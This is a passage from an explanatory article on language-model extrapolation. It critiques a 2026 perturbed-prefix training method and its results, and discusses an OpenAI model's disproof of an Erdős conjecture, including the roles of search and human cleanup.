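As with single inputs, the method can't generalise to a task that requires an unfamiliar change. For the polynomials, parity and string functions, it also needs labels for how the training tasks are related. Ousherovitch and Wang had some initial success chaining several changes, but errors can build up, and every new task requires a search.

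### Predicting from an altered prefix

Another proposal from May 2026 changes the text that a language model uses for each prediction. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, insert synonyms of a few words at random places in the prefix, and the model predicts the next token from the altered version:

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\mathbb E_{\tilde x\sim T(\cdot\mid x_{<t})}\left[p_\theta(x_t\mid\tilde x)\right]$$

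Here *T* is the random alteration of the prefix *x*₍<ₜ₎, which the method applies both in training and when generating text. The orbit transformer was similarly trained on positions with added noise, but it made its forecasts from unaltered positions.

The researchers trained three small language models on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and compared their output with human text. The table gives Mauve scores. A score of 1 means the generated and human texts have nearly the same distribution. In each cell, the first number is for standard training and the second is for altered prefixes.

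| Model | New WikiText-2 articles | Web pages | Stories from Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.83, 0.90 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.11, 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74, 0.89 | 0.47, 0.57 | 0.10, 0.17 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.82, 0.87 | 0.54, 0.58 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Altered prefixes helped everywhere, though in a test with GPT-2, altering them only in training or only during generation gave no significant gain. The average gain on new articles from the familiar source was at least as large as on the other sources, so the method seems to improve generated text in general rather than extrapolation in particular. The web pages may also have been familiar to GPT-2, because OpenAI had originally trained it on other pages from the same collection, and the fluent output suggests that the researchers started from the published model.

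A simulation designed to isolate extrapolation is also hard to interpret. The researchers randomly generated the probabilities of the next word after each word, then measured predictions after words absent from training. Altered prefixes reduced the error. But the probabilities after each word were independent of those after every other word, so there was no relation to extend. The improvement can only have come from guesses that were better for words in general, for example because they were less confident.

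Cen and colleagues prove that the method can extrapolate perfectly if, for every unfamiliar prefix, some training prefix has exactly the same distribution of altered versions. The two prefixes are then indistinguishable to the model. This condition is very strong, and inserting a few synonyms doesn't generally satisfy it, because the original words stay in place.

Their definition of perfect extrapolation also allows every model to be wrong. It requires only that models which agree on the training prefixes also agree on the unfamiliar ones. If an alteration made "7 + 5 =" indistinguishable from "7 + 4 =", every model would continue both the same way, although the correct answers differ. Agreement guarantees a correct prediction only if real text continues the two prefixes identically.

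### A proof that was not in the training data

Researchers know exactly what the small models in these experiments trained on. Leading models train on far more data, which their developers rarely publish, so researchers often can't tell whether a test problem was in the training data. Open problems in mathematics partly avoid this difficulty, because no training text can contain a proof that nobody has found.

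In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant area. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, saying that the model invented nothing fundamentally new. The result therefore looks like a new combination of known tools.

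Even so, the counterexample is evidence against the claim that such models only recombine examples close to those in their training data, because the model had to use ideas from one area of mathematics to solve a problem in another. If joining distant ideas also counts as mere recombination, then many human proofs are recombinations too, and the claim no longer predicts what a model can't do. But Scientific American reports that Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thinks belief in the conjecture had probably held people back. The counterexample may therefore have been easier to find than the conjecture's age suggests.

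The result doesn't measure how well a model extends a relation, because it involves no named quantity with a known training range. OpenAI has not released the model, and without the training data we can't tell how similar the argument is to what the model was trained on.

Training and search can also contribute to such a result. Reinforcement learning can extend a model's training range by giving it harder problems as it improves, much as a small transformer learned to add longer numbers by training on its own answers. Search helps when a program can check each attempt. If a model finds a correct proof in only one of 10,000 attempts, 20,000 attempts will produce at least one 86% of the time. The success then belongs to the whole system, because a single closed-loop generation would almost always fail. People also contributed to the Erdős result. Experts said the result would have been less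 convincing if nobody had cleaned up the model's work.
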